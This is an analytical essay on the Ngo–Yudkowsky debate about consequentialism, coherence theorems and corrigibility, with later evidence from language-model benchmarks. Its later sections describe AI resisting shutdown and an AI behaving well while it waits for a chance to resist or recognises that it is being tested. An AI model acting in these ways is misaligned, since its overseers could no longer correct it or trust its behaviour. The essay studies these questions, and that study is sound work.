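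Yudkowsky suggested two explanations, which he admitted were uncharitable. The first is that describing someone as devoted to an idea that doesn't impress your audience makes that person look odd. The second is that it is more comfortable to think a disagreement continues because the other person overrates some idea than to suspect that you are stuck on a side issue. He acknowledged that suspecting this of someone else can also be flattering.

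Ngo's explanation was simpler. He had emphasised the time machine because Yudkowsky said that a time-travel story had been crucial to his own understanding. He had emphasised consequentialism because it kept coming up in the first session as "deep problem-solving patterns". He asked what role consequentialism played if it wasn't central.

In his note of 6 November, Yudkowsky told readers to replace "Eliezer's main reply is" in such summaries with "Eliezer replied that", which reports what he said without guessing at what he believed. This is a good rule for reporting a conversation, but the resulting summary doesn't show how much his view depends on the argument, which people need to know if they are looking for a crux. Two days later, Shah asked him whether refuting this argument would change his overall view a great deal or hardly at all.

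Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that he talked about consequentialism because people kept getting stuck on it. That explains why it took up so much of the conversation, but not how much depends on it. An idea can be essential to an argument even if it is seldom mentioned. Soares's description of consequentialism as an obvious background fact, in Yudkowsky's eyes, suggests that it is this kind of idea. This dispute is therefore poor evidence that Ngo misunderstood it.

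Other corrections were about certainty. Ngo first wrote that people's alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky said this was like lying down to die, because he was describing where people were heading and they could still change course. Ngo's next version had the same fault until he added "on our current trajectory".

Soares thought Ngo probably understood the distinction already and advised him to say so explicitly. He also thought Yudkowsky should accept "you can't" as reasonable shorthand for the claim that you don't get the safe version by default and people aren't on course to have the time to find it. If Soares was right, these corrections support the poor-format explanation, since writing a short summary makes people more likely to drop qualifications they understand.

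### The chat format and the write-up with Cotra

Yudkowsky blamed the format for some of the confusion. He had come with guesses about where Ngo would get stuck, but Ngo had come with questions, so Yudkowsky's answers sometimes looked evasive. He thought it would have looked better if both of them had stated their positions first. On 14 September, Ngo said that they were getting less and less out of the format. Yudkowsky thought they might only need someone to stop them from digressing into abstractions. Ngo wasn't so sure, because much of the argument seemed to depend on some of those abstractions. Afterwards, Yudkowsky was surprised by how poorly he had stuck to concrete details.

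One explanation also stayed out of the conversations because they were going to be published. On 5 September, Ngo was most hopeful about asking what the deep problem-solving patterns were, since the answer would then be public. He gave this lower priority after Yudkowsky mentioned working with Ajeya Cotra on the same intuitions. Later that day, Ngo asked when that work would be public and whether a rough outline would be useful in the meantime. Yudkowsky thought an outline might be useful but didn't want to attempt one that day. He also didn't want to refer Ngo to Cotra's material, even if she agreed, because other readers then couldn't follow the conversation.

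The write-up was therefore not public when the debate began, and Ngo had to discuss the intuitions without it, which was a disadvantage of the format. But the format can't explain most of the failure, because Yudkowsky's essay on coherence hadn't conveyed the intuitions either. Written comments also cleared up several misunderstandings within days, but Ngo remained unconvinced.

### Soares's restatement

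Soares wrote his notes because he wasn't sure Ngo had understood two of Yudkowsky's points. One was that the consequentialism is in the plan, not in the thinking that produced it. Soares saw the exchange about the cat as evidence that Yudkowsky and Ngo were thinking about the concept in very different ways, so he began with plans instead.

Saving the world seems to require a long series of clever actions, because if a few simple ones were enough, people could start now. A plan that long might fail, but one that worked would probably need ways to correct its course, as in his example of founding a company.

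Soares thought this also applied when a person and an AI revise a plan together as they go, because working that way is itself a plan and, insofar as it succeeds, also steers events towards a target. This is true, but Soares worried that the target could be anything, and a person who takes part in every revision may have some influence over it. His argument shows that the person and the AI together would be powerful, but it gives less reason to expect them to aim at something people don't want.

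His second point was that a plan works to the extent that its parts work together. A clumsy plan ignores circumstances, includes impossible actions or has actions that undo one another, as the orange trader's do. Soares compared planning to picturing a maze. For the picture to be accurate, the walls you imagine have to depend somehow on evidence of the real ones. You might also imagine a wall where it is politically convenient, or leave out distant parts because light and time are limited, but the picture will still be accurate exactly to the extent that you use the evidence well. Soares meant his claim about plans and consequentialism in the same way.

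He said the claim about the maze should feel fairly tautological, which may be why someone could accept the parallel claim about plans without alarm. If a plan is consequentialist to the extent that its parts serve an outcome, a good soup recipe is consequentialist too. To draw a conclusion about danger from this definition, one has to know how powerful a plan must be to save the world.

The laser analogy makes this a matter of degree. The light waves in a laser are in step with one another, unlike those from a lamp, so its beam can stay narrow over a long distance. Yudkowsky had used the comparison on 8 September to explain how a limited mind can be coherent. Someone who reasons correctly about arithmetic reaches a true statement about numbers through many separate steps, although nothing in their head checks each step against every number. Each step only has to follow from the ones before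 it. Soares then applied the comparison to plans.

Soares guessed that Ngo understood all this and perhaps even accepted it. He thought Ngo disagreed with the next step, that only laser-like plans are strong enough to save the world. He imagined Ngo answering that people had better find a way to save it without such plans, and citing recent systems such as AlphaGo, GPT and AlphaFold as evidence that this was possible. Soares admitted that GPT had surprised him. But he still expected that systems built from shallow patterns would neither save the world nor destroy it, and he spent almost none of his effort on aligning them.

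Soares suggested that Yudkowsky expected no long period between shallow systems and laser-like ones, whereas Ngo placed much of his hope in that period, when people could learn practical alignment and perhaps save the world with the systems they had. Ngo partly confirmed this guess with a thumbs-up on 14 September. Yudkowsky said that his model allowed for such a period, although he later added that he would be very pleasantly surprised if the world spent five years with AIs that dramatically increased its output.

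Yudkowsky then described a task that he thought people couldn't get an AI to do without the world ending. The AI would have to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, on a plate. He thought the critical step was to invent a whole field of engineering where nobody could easily run lots of detailed simulations. Ngo called the task a pretty reasonable bar, but the two still expected different things to happen before an AI could do it. The example doesn't rely on the word "consequentialism", so their different expectations are good evidence of a real disagreement.

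### Predicting and paraphrasing each other

Yudkowsky twice asked Ngo to predict what he would say, which is a harder test than summarising what he had already said. On 5 September, he asked Ngo to guess why he considered solving scientific problems more dangerous than proving theorems. Ngo answered that people have to judge scientific results, whereas a machine can check a proof, and that science requires a lot of knowledge about the real world. Yudkowsky accepted both points and added that designing an experiment is already a form of planning, because the AI has to search for a set-up whose results will differ depending on which hypothesis is true.

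On 8 September, Ngo predicted that Yudkowsky would make the point about plans that earn good ratings, but Yudkowsky answered that any plan is a path to an outcome.

Both of Ngo's predictions included points that Yudkowsky accepted, but omitted the one that depends on seeing planning itself as consequentialist. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that Ngo lacked the background. But both predictions came before Soares's notes, and nobody repeated the test in the 14 September session.

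Yudkowsky also had trouble stating Ngo's views. When Ngo asked him on 5 September to summarise Ngo's position, he doubted that he could do it without caricature. On 14 September, Soares suggested that Yudkowsky and Ngo paraphrase each other's views about evidence. Yudkowsky said he would have more trouble than usual because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out, and they moved on to governments. Ngo had said that he was against that kind of helplessness too, so some of the misunderstanding may have been Yudkowsky's.

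At the end of that session, Ngo said he had "a pretty reasonable broad outline" of Yudkowsky's views. He hadn't changed his mind much, plausibly because he hadn't had time to absorb them, and he expected to move partway toward Yudkowsky's position later. In a comment under the published log, he said he could probably come up with an analogy about as good as Soares's laser analogy, but he still didn't know why Yudkowsky found the concept so much more compelling than he did. He thought Yudkowsky might understand its details and implications better, or they might have different intuitions about how to treat high-level abstractions.

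In another comment, Ngo told Yudkowsky that "you have the abstraction in your head, and I don't". These comments are compatible if Ngo understood the outline of the argument but had no rule for applying the concept to new cases. He could then explain why a plan is like a laser but not check whether Yudkowsky's conclusion about some future AI followed.

### What Wentworth and Shah understood

The best testimony for Yudkowsky's claim about missing background comes from Wentworth, who commented that he relied on a similar skill but couldn't teach it quickly. He thought even many LessWrong readers lacked it. He also sympathised with Ngo, since being told repeatedly that you can't see something is extremely frustrating.

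But Wentworth was talking about a general skill for recognising powerful theories, and he wasn't sure that he and Yudkowsky agreed about consequentialism itself. Systems that pursue outcomes tend to become roughly coherent, but he thought coherence and consequentialism could each occur without the other.

His example of coherence without consequentialism came from physics. Lifting a one-kilogram ball by two metres takes about 20 joules of work against gravity, and the same amount comes back when the ball comes down, whatever route it takes. The gravitational field has no goal, yet no loop through it gains or loses energy, just as no loop of trades leaves a consistent trader worse off.

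Wentworth also thought that an agent with enormous resources could reach its goal without being very coherent. The orange trader loses one orange each round, but if it starts with a million and needs only a thousand, it can repeat its mistake hundreds of thousands of times and still succeed.

Ngo replied that Yudkowsky would probably see Wentworth's less coherent consequentialism as a distorted reflection of a single deeper concept closely related to expected utility. He recalled Yudkowsky saying he had switched to the word "consequentialism" mainly because people kept misunderstanding "expected utility maximisation". Wentworth said he knew of no good mathematical formulation of what he thought Yudkowsky meant, which made it harder to check that two people meant the same thing. If even someone who has the skill can't be sure he shares Yudkowsky's concept, then the misunderstanding came partly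 from the concept being unclear, and not only from missing background.

Shah tried to state the argument for outsiders in a draft for the Alignment Newsletter, which he and Yudkowsky discussed by email in November 2021. He wrote that plans with a very large effect on the world are consequentialist, because the simplest way to produce them is to forecast what might happen, consider the consequences and search for ways around obstacles. He added that long lists of shallow heuristics probably wouldn't be enough for impressive results, so selecting AIs for such results would eventually produce systems that reason this way, though it wouldn't determine what their plans aim at.

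Yudkowsky asked Shah not to call this his main argument. Shah had also written that people should expect a catastrophe unless they found a way to constrain the goals of an AI's plans. Yudkowsky wanted him to say "by default", because he didn't want to rule out other solutions. Shah had reported him as saying that a plan could be dangerous even if no "agent" specifically wanted its goal. Yudkowsky said he would never put it that way and would try to avoid the word "agent".

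Yudkowsky objected most strongly to the word "plausible". Shah had written that Yudkowsky found it plausible but unlikely that narrow AI could do better alignment research than people. Yudkowsky replied that it was just not plausible, because any system that did such powerful work would be dangerous regardless of its method. Shah said he had taken the word from Yudkowsky's own remark that a similar development was "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles". Yudkowsky had meant that it was more likely than other miracles, but Shah's summary left out that comparison.

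Ngo also corrected the draft's account of his views. He didn't want to limit his claim to "narrow AI", since he also had in mind general systems that answer questions without acting in the world. He also rejected a sentence that attributed to him the view that people would use narrow AI to save the world but not to destroy it. Ngo and Yudkowsky more likely both had corrections because long conversations are hard to compress, as Shah had warned when he sent the draft, than because Shah had missed both men's ideas.

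Yudkowsky didn't dispute Shah's account of why high-impact plans are consequentialist, though he corrected single words elsewhere in the same text. This suggests he accepted the account, but doesn't prove it. Shah put the consequentialism in the reasoning that produces a plan, whereas Soares had put it in the plan itself. Yudkowsky let Shah's wording stand, although this difference had caused trouble with the cat and the hypothetical planner.

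Shah then said he was in "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger, that high-impact plans require it, and that people will build AIs that produce such plans. He was still more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He thought precautions that don't solve the problem could raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal. For example, if an AI only states its plans, a plan that leads to extinction has to be complicated enough to fool the people who carry it out. Such precautions might keep people safe until their AIs were capable of a pivotal act. Shah also thought there was a real chance that AIs would end up with good enough goals without much work on alignment, and he expected people to cooperate somewhat to avoid the riskiest projects.

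Shah is the clearest case of someone who accepted the idea but rejected the conclusion. He expected the heuristics inside AI systems to gradually become less shallow until they amounted to consequentialist planning, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. Neither of them could have learned how quickly that change would come from more exercises on cats and shutdown buttons.

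## What would count as evidence against the claim

Shah and Yudkowsky would need evidence from AI systems to settle how quickly shallow heuristics turn into consequentialist planning. But evidence can count against a claim only if the claim rules something out. The coherence theorems are the most exact part of Yudkowsky's case, so they are a natural place to look for what it rules out.

### What one theorem proves

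The best-known theorem comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It is about lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. As Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets it out, we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent likes one of them at least as much as the other.
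- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% brings the same thing either way. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good to it as Y.

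The numbers come from the last condition. Suppose you prefer coffee to tea and tea to water, and a 70% chance of coffee with a 30% chance of water is exactly as good to you as tea. If we set the utility of coffee at 1 and water at 0, tea has a utility of 0.7. The other conditions ensure that numbers found this way are consistent. The scale is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

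None of the four conditions mentions losing money or failing at a task, so you need a separate argument to show why an agent shouldn't break them. The usual one is the money pump, which Gustafsson uses to defend expected utility theory in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). In one of his examples, you can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in your coffee and two, or between two and three, so you prefer the smaller amount in each pair. If you can taste the difference between one and three, and like three better, your preferences form a cycle, and someone can charge you for trades that take you back to where you started.

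### The agent that only twitches

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, suppose a robot only twitches, once a second for ten seconds, and a utility function gives it a point for each second in which it does exactly what its program makes it do. The robot scores 10 and any other behaviour scores less, so it maximises expected utility. Nobody can pump money from it, yet it has no goals in any ordinary sense.

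The function needs a rule that the robot gets no more points after its first departure from the program. Suppose a rock will crush the robot after three seconds unless it spends the third second stepping aside. Without the rule, stepping aside would score 9 and twitching only 3. The rule makes twitching score highest again.

The trick works because the function ranks whole histories of the world, including the robot's own movements. That makes even the orange trader coherent, since it may value going round the loop. Shah noted that the theorem becomes more interesting if the agent has preferences only about states of the world at a single moment. But such preferences can't cover everything people care about. For example, a snapshot of the world may not show whether someone kept a promise.

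Shah argued against the idea that intelligence alone implies goals. He left for another essay the idea that people are likely to build AIs with goals. That idea depends on facts about developers and training that no theorem can establish.

*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Yudkowsky offers one such connection in his answer to Shah. If training grades an AI by later outcomes, strategies that go in circles get worse grades, and natural selection treats organisms in much the same way. A trader trained on how many oranges it has at the end of the day will stop trading in circles, even though doing so maximizes some utility function.

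This is a good answer, but its conclusion depends on the grading, when it had seemed to depend on the theorem. One critic imagined a classroom stock market in which the pupils don't care about play money and only want prices to show their favourite numbers, so they pass up easy profits. Another commenter replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, and that more consistent traders would then set the prices. That is probably true of a market, where traders who waste their money eventually can't trade. For an AI, it depends on what its trainers reward and how much waste they tolerate.

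Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that a pressure towards coherence can make some behaviours more likely without excluding any. Suppose half of a hundred AI designs only twitch and the other half pursue goals in a muddled way. Removing inconsistencies leaves the twitchers as they are and makes the others pursue their goals more effectively, so the average design becomes more goal-directed. If Grace is right, a single twitching robot neither proves nor disproves the claim, and one has to look for a trend towards goal-directedness across many designs.

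Shah has accepted that the argument holds if you assume that an agent cares about things and that those things are fairly simple. But he thinks making that assumption means assuming from the start that the agent has goals.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's objection is about completeness. He reviewed the theorems people cite and found none stating that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk a dominated strategy, meaning one that is sometimes worse and never better than some available alternative. Dutch book arguments do show how to sell someone a set of bets that is bound to lose, but Thornley explains that they constrain only how strongly an agent believes things, not what it prefers.

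An agent with incomplete preferences can't rank some options against each other. You may be unable to rank a career in music against one in law, for example. This differs from finding them equally good, because then an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would decide the matter, and for most people it wouldn't. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves allowed that incomplete preferences may be more realistic than complete ones, in a passage that Karni and Vierø quote at the start of a paper on the subject.

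If your preferences have gaps, you can avoid being money-pumped by never taking an option worse than one you have already turned down. Suppose you have no preference between a law job and a music job, even when the law job pays £100 less. You could swap the law job for the music job, then swap back to the law job at £100 less, and end up worse off than when you began. The rule has you refuse the second swap, and you still have no utility function that ranks music against law.

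A critic commenting on Thornley's essay thought its title was plainly wrong, since the theorems are real and concern a kind of coherence. The critic also found completeness reasonable, and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences that doesn't seem very dumb. The request is fair, but it shifts the question from what the theorems prove to what useful AIs will be like.

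*Why Not Subagents?* develops a stronger reply from Soares. Here the agent is a committee that accepts a change only if every member agrees. In a made-up example with two members, change X would give the first member 5 points and take 1 from the second, while change Y would do the reverse. The committee would refuse both. But if the members don't yet know which change will come up, and think X and Y equally likely, they can agree in advance to accept either, and each expects to gain 2 points. After that agreement, the committee prefers X to the status quo, although it had no preference between them before. Agents with gaps in their preferences may therefore tend to fill them in by binding or modifying themselves.

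The reply shows that an agent could gain by closing a gap in its preferences, which is weaker than showing that gaps make it exploitable. The agent also has to notice the opportunity and be able to bind itself. This matters for the shutdown exercise, because Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to keep an AI from resisting shutdown. If an AI valued finishing and shutdown equally, a small disadvantage to either option could tip it toward the other. An AI with a gap between the two would be harder to tip, provided it didn't close the gap.

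### What has to be added

The claim can rule out behaviour only if its defenders say what the agent cares about before they look at what it does. The orange trader makes a mistake only if it wants more oranges and doesn't value trading for its own sake. Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes this kind of assumption. In its example, someone prefers pineapple to mushrooms on pizza, and the essay assumes they would pay a penny to switch because that is realistic, not because it follows logically from the preference.

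The preferences also have to stay fairly stable. *Is strong coherence anti natural* gives a testable definition of strong coherence, in which a system's decisions approximately maximise the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. It argues that people and animals don't fit this definition because what they value depends on context. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* adds that mammals value play, friendship and love for their own sake, although these evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce.

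The mammals are good evidence that a creature shaped by selection need not aim at what selection rewarded. Yudkowsky agrees, and this is part of why he worries. The mammals are weaker evidence against planning, since someone who loves their children for the children's own sake can still plan effectively for them. The observation about context would weaken his claim more if it held for people doing the difficult, extended work he has in mind.

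### Wentworth's bacteria

In the comments under Ngo and Yudkowsky's log of 14 September, someone asked for examples of nontrivial predictions, and Wentworth offered a class of them about bacteria. He said he hadn't seen any results on whether they held, so readers could treat them as advance predictions.

A bacterium needs resources such as amino acids, membrane lipids and ATP, which carries energy around the cell. It can often convert A into B and B into A, because some environments are rich in A and others in B. If converting A to B and back uses up energy, you would expect the cell to suppress one of the two reactions. Wentworth extended this to any number of reactions. At a given time, you should be able to assign each substance a "value" such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

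In this invented example, A and one unit of ATP make B, and B turns back into A without returning the ATP. One unit of ATP is worth 1.

| Surroundings | Value of A | Value of B | A + ATP → B | B → A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich in B | 5 | 3 | 6 in, 3 out: suppress | 3 in, 5 out: run |
| Rich in A | 3 | 5 | 4 in, 5 out: run | 5 in, 3 out: suppress |

The values change with the surroundings, but no values allow the cell to run both reactions at once, because the first requires B to be worth at least 1 more than A and the second requires B to be worth no more than A. The same test works for longer loops. Positive values exist exactly when no combination of the running reactions uses up something on the list without producing anything on the list.

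A biologist could look for violations of this prediction. The list of resources is fixed in advance, so nobody can save the theory by claiming afterwards that wasting ATP is one of the bacterium's goals. Wentworth limited the prediction to reactions that the cell speeds up with catalysts, because it has few ways to stop spontaneous ones. He also expected many exceptions in signalling networks, where cells use energy to hold a concentration steady or respond quickly.

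That prediction uses utility without uncertainty. For expected utility, Wentworth turned to stored resources such as fat. The value of a stored resource should be a weighted average of its values in the surroundings the organism might face next, with the same weights for every resource. If one store is worth 10 in a famine and 2 in times of plenty, and the organism treats it as worth 4, the implied weight on famine is 25%. A second store, worth 6 in a famine and 2 in plenty, should then be worth 3. If the organism treats it as worth 5, the implied weight on famine is 75%, which is inconsistent with the first store.

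Ngo thought that gathering more examples like this was one of the most promising ways to close the gap between Yudkowsky's understanding of consequentialism and other people's. But natural selection has acted against waste in the bacteria for billions of years, so a successful prediction would show that strong selection for using resources well produces consistent values. It wouldn't show how strong the selection in AI training is, or what an AI would value.

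### Shimi's complaint

Wentworth had added that if the prediction failed, we would probably have discovered something interesting, most likely that the organism spends resources on a useful function nobody has understood yet. Adam Shimi objected that this sounded to him as if the theory would survive even if the prediction were false, and he wanted to know which parts of the theory could fail in a way that mattered.

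Wentworth answered that the second step was also a falsifiable prediction. If biologists investigate the anomaly and find nothing new, that is "a very big strike against expected utility theory". He thought many theories work like this. A prediction often fails because some side assumption of the model doesn't hold, and one should then be able to find that assumption. Shimi called this a great framing.

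Astronomy has an example of each kind. When Uranus deviated from the orbit predicted by Newton's theory, astronomers looked for an unseen planet and found Neptune. They also looked for a planet, which they named Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it didn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

Another commenter quoted the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who had puzzled over nerve cells whose layout seemed to slow down their signals. Once he stopped assuming that every signal must pass through the cell body, he saw that the layout saved time, space and material. His search for a hidden function succeeded, although he was explaining facts he already knew.

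Wentworth's answer works only if the search can fail. A biologist can always suggest one more function, so each suggested function needs its own test, such as blocking the wasteful loop and seeing whether the bacterium does worse. It also helps to say in advance how often the searches should succeed. Suppose Wentworth's theory implies that biologists will find a real function behind 80% of the anomalies they study, and a rival theory implies 30%. If they study ten and find a function in only three, that result is about 340 times more likely under the rival theory.

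Shimi also complained, more broadly, that when Ngo asked why anyone should believe the theory, Yudkowsky kept answering as though Ngo were demanding a show of modesty. Shimi thought Ngo was asking which ways of thinking Yudkowsky was using and why they should lead to the truth. Yudkowsky had mentioned that explaining how to judge different kinds of ideas would take a series of essays he didn't have time to write. Shimi said such a series could clear up much of the confusion, and suggested some questions for it to cover. Another commenter told Shimi, "Sounds like you should try writing it," and guessed that Yudkowsky could think of many equally valuable series on other topics.

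Ngo doubted that the series would help much. He said philosophy of science had done very little to improve science, and that people would learn more from having Yudkowsky correct their specific mistakes. Shimi answered that he wanted a researcher to describe how he had built up his own intuitions, rather than rules from outsiders. He thought scientists had a good record of that kind of reflection.

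Shimi later wrote an essay about Yudkowsky's deep and shallow knowledge. In his interpretation, deep knowledge is much better for ruling out what won't work than for picking out the correct hypothesis. This would explain why Yudkowsky confidently rejected so many alignment proposals but offered so few forecasts. It would also make thermodynamics the right comparison, because the most famous results in thermodynamics are about what nobody can build.

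### The comparison with thermodynamics

A commenter called Vaniver gave the example of the Carnot limit, the highest efficiency a heat engine can reach. If someone showed him an engine that beat the limit, he would suspect an unseen source of energy rather than conclude that thermodynamics was wrong. But enough such engines would convince him that it was wrong, and so would a new theory that explained both these engines and the old observations.

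The limit on a heat engine's efficiency depends only on the temperatures at which it takes in and releases heat. An engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/500, or 40%, of the heat into work, which is 400 joules from every 1,000. An engine that delivered 450 would break the limit, and anyone with a thermometer and the right meters could check. If the inventor has hidden a battery in the casing, you can open it or wait for the battery to run down.

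A theory about what nobody can do is testable as long as it specifies the result it forbids. The Carnot limit does this with quantities that people measure separately from the engine's performance. An agent's utilities are harder to measure independently. When Ngo described an agent whose honour makes it turn down money, honour could explain away the apparent violation, but nobody could measure it separately. Wentworth's bacteria are a better case because a chemist can measure ATP.

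Vaniver said he couldn't imagine a universe in which addition was wrong, or one that had all the elements of evolution without evolution happening. Shimi replied that addition may be beyond doubt but is still the wrong tool for things whose order matters, and that evolution could likewise be a fine theory and still a poor guide to how people build AI. Vaniver found this reasonable, and thought it made more sense to ask how you could tell that a theory is relevant to a subject than what the theory predicts.

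Dxu, who had compared expected utility to the conservation of energy, wanted critics to do more than this. They should pick an aspect of the theory, show where AI differs, and explain why that difference undermines the conclusion. This is good advice, and it is just as useful to defenders. Anyone applying the Carnot limit to an engine has to show that the engine runs on heat, and another commenter corrected Vaniver for leaving out the word "heat".

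Lukas Gloor proposed testing whether a theory fits by trying to build counterexamples. If someone says that AGI is just the next step in capitalism, a possible counterexample is a misaligned AI that kills everyone and ends all competition. Gloor thought that if the theory fits, each supposed counterexample will turn out to be an unusual instance of it. Ngo pointed out that a believer could call the killer AI further proof of how destructive capitalism is. He asked how to tell a counterexample from an unusual instance, and Gloor answered only, "You know it when you see it."

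Expected utility has the same problem. A cat, a footballer and an honourable man can all count as instances of it if the defender decides case by case, so it is important to write down in advance what would not count.

### What would count against the claim about AI

Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens by default in the first systems that people are likely to build. Evidence against it has to come from AIs that do very hard work and that nobody carefully engineered to be safe.

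One piece of evidence against the claim would be an AI that can found a new field of engineering, as Yudkowsky's strawberry task requires, but is poor at planning against people and slow to learn it. His comparison with red and blue cars implies that planning against people should need little extra training. If the engineering took a year of training and planning against people took another ten months, the comparison would be wrong for the abilities that matter most, but it would hold if the extra training took only a week.

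Testers could also check Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI which solves many new problems will roughly multiply values by probabilities. They could fix the outcomes beforehand, vary the odds and the payoffs, and see whether any stable set of weights fits the AI's choices. If none did, and the AI still succeeded at long, difficult projects, that would count against his claim. The testers would need to rule out new information, which can give an AI a good reason to choose differently. They would also need tasks where waste makes failure more likely, because Wentworth's agent with enormous resources can reach its goal while wasting most of them.

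Corrigibility offers a more direct test. Suppose an AI reliably finds its way around broken tools, missing data and uncooperative suppliers, but lets people switch it off even when that ruins the project. If this happened without special training and continued as the AI became more capable, it would be strong evidence against the idea that corrigibility conflicts with powerful planning. But an AI waiting for a better opportunity to resist would behave the same way. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence if the AI can tell that it is being tested, so people would need situations it can't recognise as tests or some way to examine its reasoning.

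Gloor thought there might already be human evidence of this kind. Some people care more about whom they help and respect than about how the world turns out. They accept correction from others and don't focus much on goals of their own. He thought this suggested that corrigibility might be a natural trait. Yudkowsky could answer, as he did about von Neumann, that such departures from consequentialism fade among the most capable people. That answer is testable only if he says how capable a person or an AI has to be, since otherwise no evidence could count against the claim.

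An AI that did such work by combining many shallow patterns would also count against Yudkowsky, but only if testers could recognise shallow patterns without looking at what the patterns achieve.

Soares's version of Yudkowsky's claim is that a plan works exactly to the extent that it is consequentialist. If so, AIs that get better at long and difficult tasks should also become more consistent in what they pursue and harder to divert from it. A large rise in ability without any such change would be evidence against the claim. Some defenders of the argument say that no evidence from existing AIs can count against it, because it is about AGI, but Soares's version covers any plan that works, much as the Carnot limit covers engines of every size. Yudkowsky expects a fairly sharp transition and might not be surprised to see no change at first, so he would have to say at what level of ability that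 would surprise him.

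## What language models since 2021 show about the claim

If Soares was right that a plan works exactly to the extent that it is consequentialist, the language models of the past five years should offer some evidence. Ngo and Yudkowsky's most frequent example in September 2021 was GPT-3. They and Soares said where they thought such systems were heading, but mostly offered suspicions and imagined cases rather than forecasts with dates. Researchers have since tested whether newer models have consistent preferences and whether their failures follow a consistent direction.

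### Scaling and the missing dial

On 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky said he suspected that "Stack More Layers", meaning training ever larger networks like GPT-3, would not by itself lead to a GPT-6 that was a true AGI. One of his reasons was that people could run DeepMind's MuZero at a greater search depth, but not GPT-3. He thought the system that kills everyone would probably have such a setting, which would make it more dangerous when turned up. On 8 September he added that GPT-N would probably not approach superintelligence before systems that looked different ended the world, but that he could be wrong.

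Developers did add something to the layers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) explains that they now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Users can let many of these models think for longer, which improves their results. This setting is roughly the kind of dial that GPT-3 lacked.

Yudkowsky deserves some credit for naming the missing feature beforehand. But his suspicion about scaling alone remains untested, because developers changed the training before anyone found out how far scaling alone would go. The new systems also look less different from GPT-3 than he seems to have expected, since they are still large language models with further training.

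Ngo said he would be significantly less optimistic if language models could reason only after training on tasks in complex reinforcement learning environments. GPT-3 had already done some reasoning without such training, so that condition was not met. However, developers have since relied on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, and Hägele and colleagues write that a language model is not an optimiser until someone trains it to act as one. Ngo's distinction between understanding the world and pursuing goals in it may well have been correct about GPT-3, but it is less reassuring if developers deliberately train models to do both.

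When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how to recognise a shallow pattern, Yudkowsky suggested giving the system an example slightly outside its training data and watching it fail. He would have liked to say that GPT-4, which did not yet exist, might learn to multiply 27 by 18 and still be unable to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. But he gave up the example because, he admitted, OpenAI's Codex had already shown that the two tasks were very close together. Either Codex's patterns were deeper than he thought, or shallow patterns carry over to new tasks better than he thought. The second possibility would weaken his reason for expecting dangerous planning to come with the ability to solve hard problems.

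### The expected sharp change

In his notes of 12 September, Soares said he expected a "phase shift" that would come only when AIs could make plans deep enough to do frightening things. He thought the real problems of alignment would come after it. A week earlier, Yudkowsky had said he mostly expected the world to spend less than five years with AGIs of about human ability before someone could scale one up enough to destroy the world.

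The most relevant measurements come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In the January figures, which predate the correction, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

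Progress therefore sped up, but it came through a series of models rather than in one leap. This fits Ngo's view better than Soares's. Ngo had said beforehand that AIs could probably become much more intelligent than humans before they needed the deep patterns that make them pursue goals in the world. If he was right, many useful systems should appear before a dangerous one.

But Soares expected a change in how AIs plan, and a steady rise in task length doesn't rule that out. He could say that the change is still to come, or that it happened somewhere along the curve and METR's tasks didn't reveal it. He never said what length of task would be too long for a shallow system, so no value on METR's chart would have refuted him.

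Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to discussing particular products on 14 September, when Ngo asked for the most impressive technology that would be on sale before AGI killed everyone. Yudkowsky said this was incredibly hard to predict. Pressed for a rough guess, he said he wouldn't be surprised by online anime companions that held impressively humanlike conversations. Ngo had expected something more advanced. By 2025, researchers were testing language models on fixing bugs in real software, which goes well beyond conversation. This counts slightly in Ngo's favour, but Yudkowsky had offered the companions as a science-fiction scenario, not as a limit.

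Yudkowsky also said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. In November he called this incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if". Almost nothing that happens with self-driving cars could be evidence against the reworded claim.

### Hours and weeks

Ngo described a possible AI scientist that people had trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It would be very good at finding patterns in the data, but if run for a week or a month, it would forget what it was doing, much as GPT-3 lost track of a long text. He reasoned that long-term memory is a specific skill, and nobody had trained the AI to have it. He thought people could keep an AI this way by training it on tasks where a long attention span brought no benefit.

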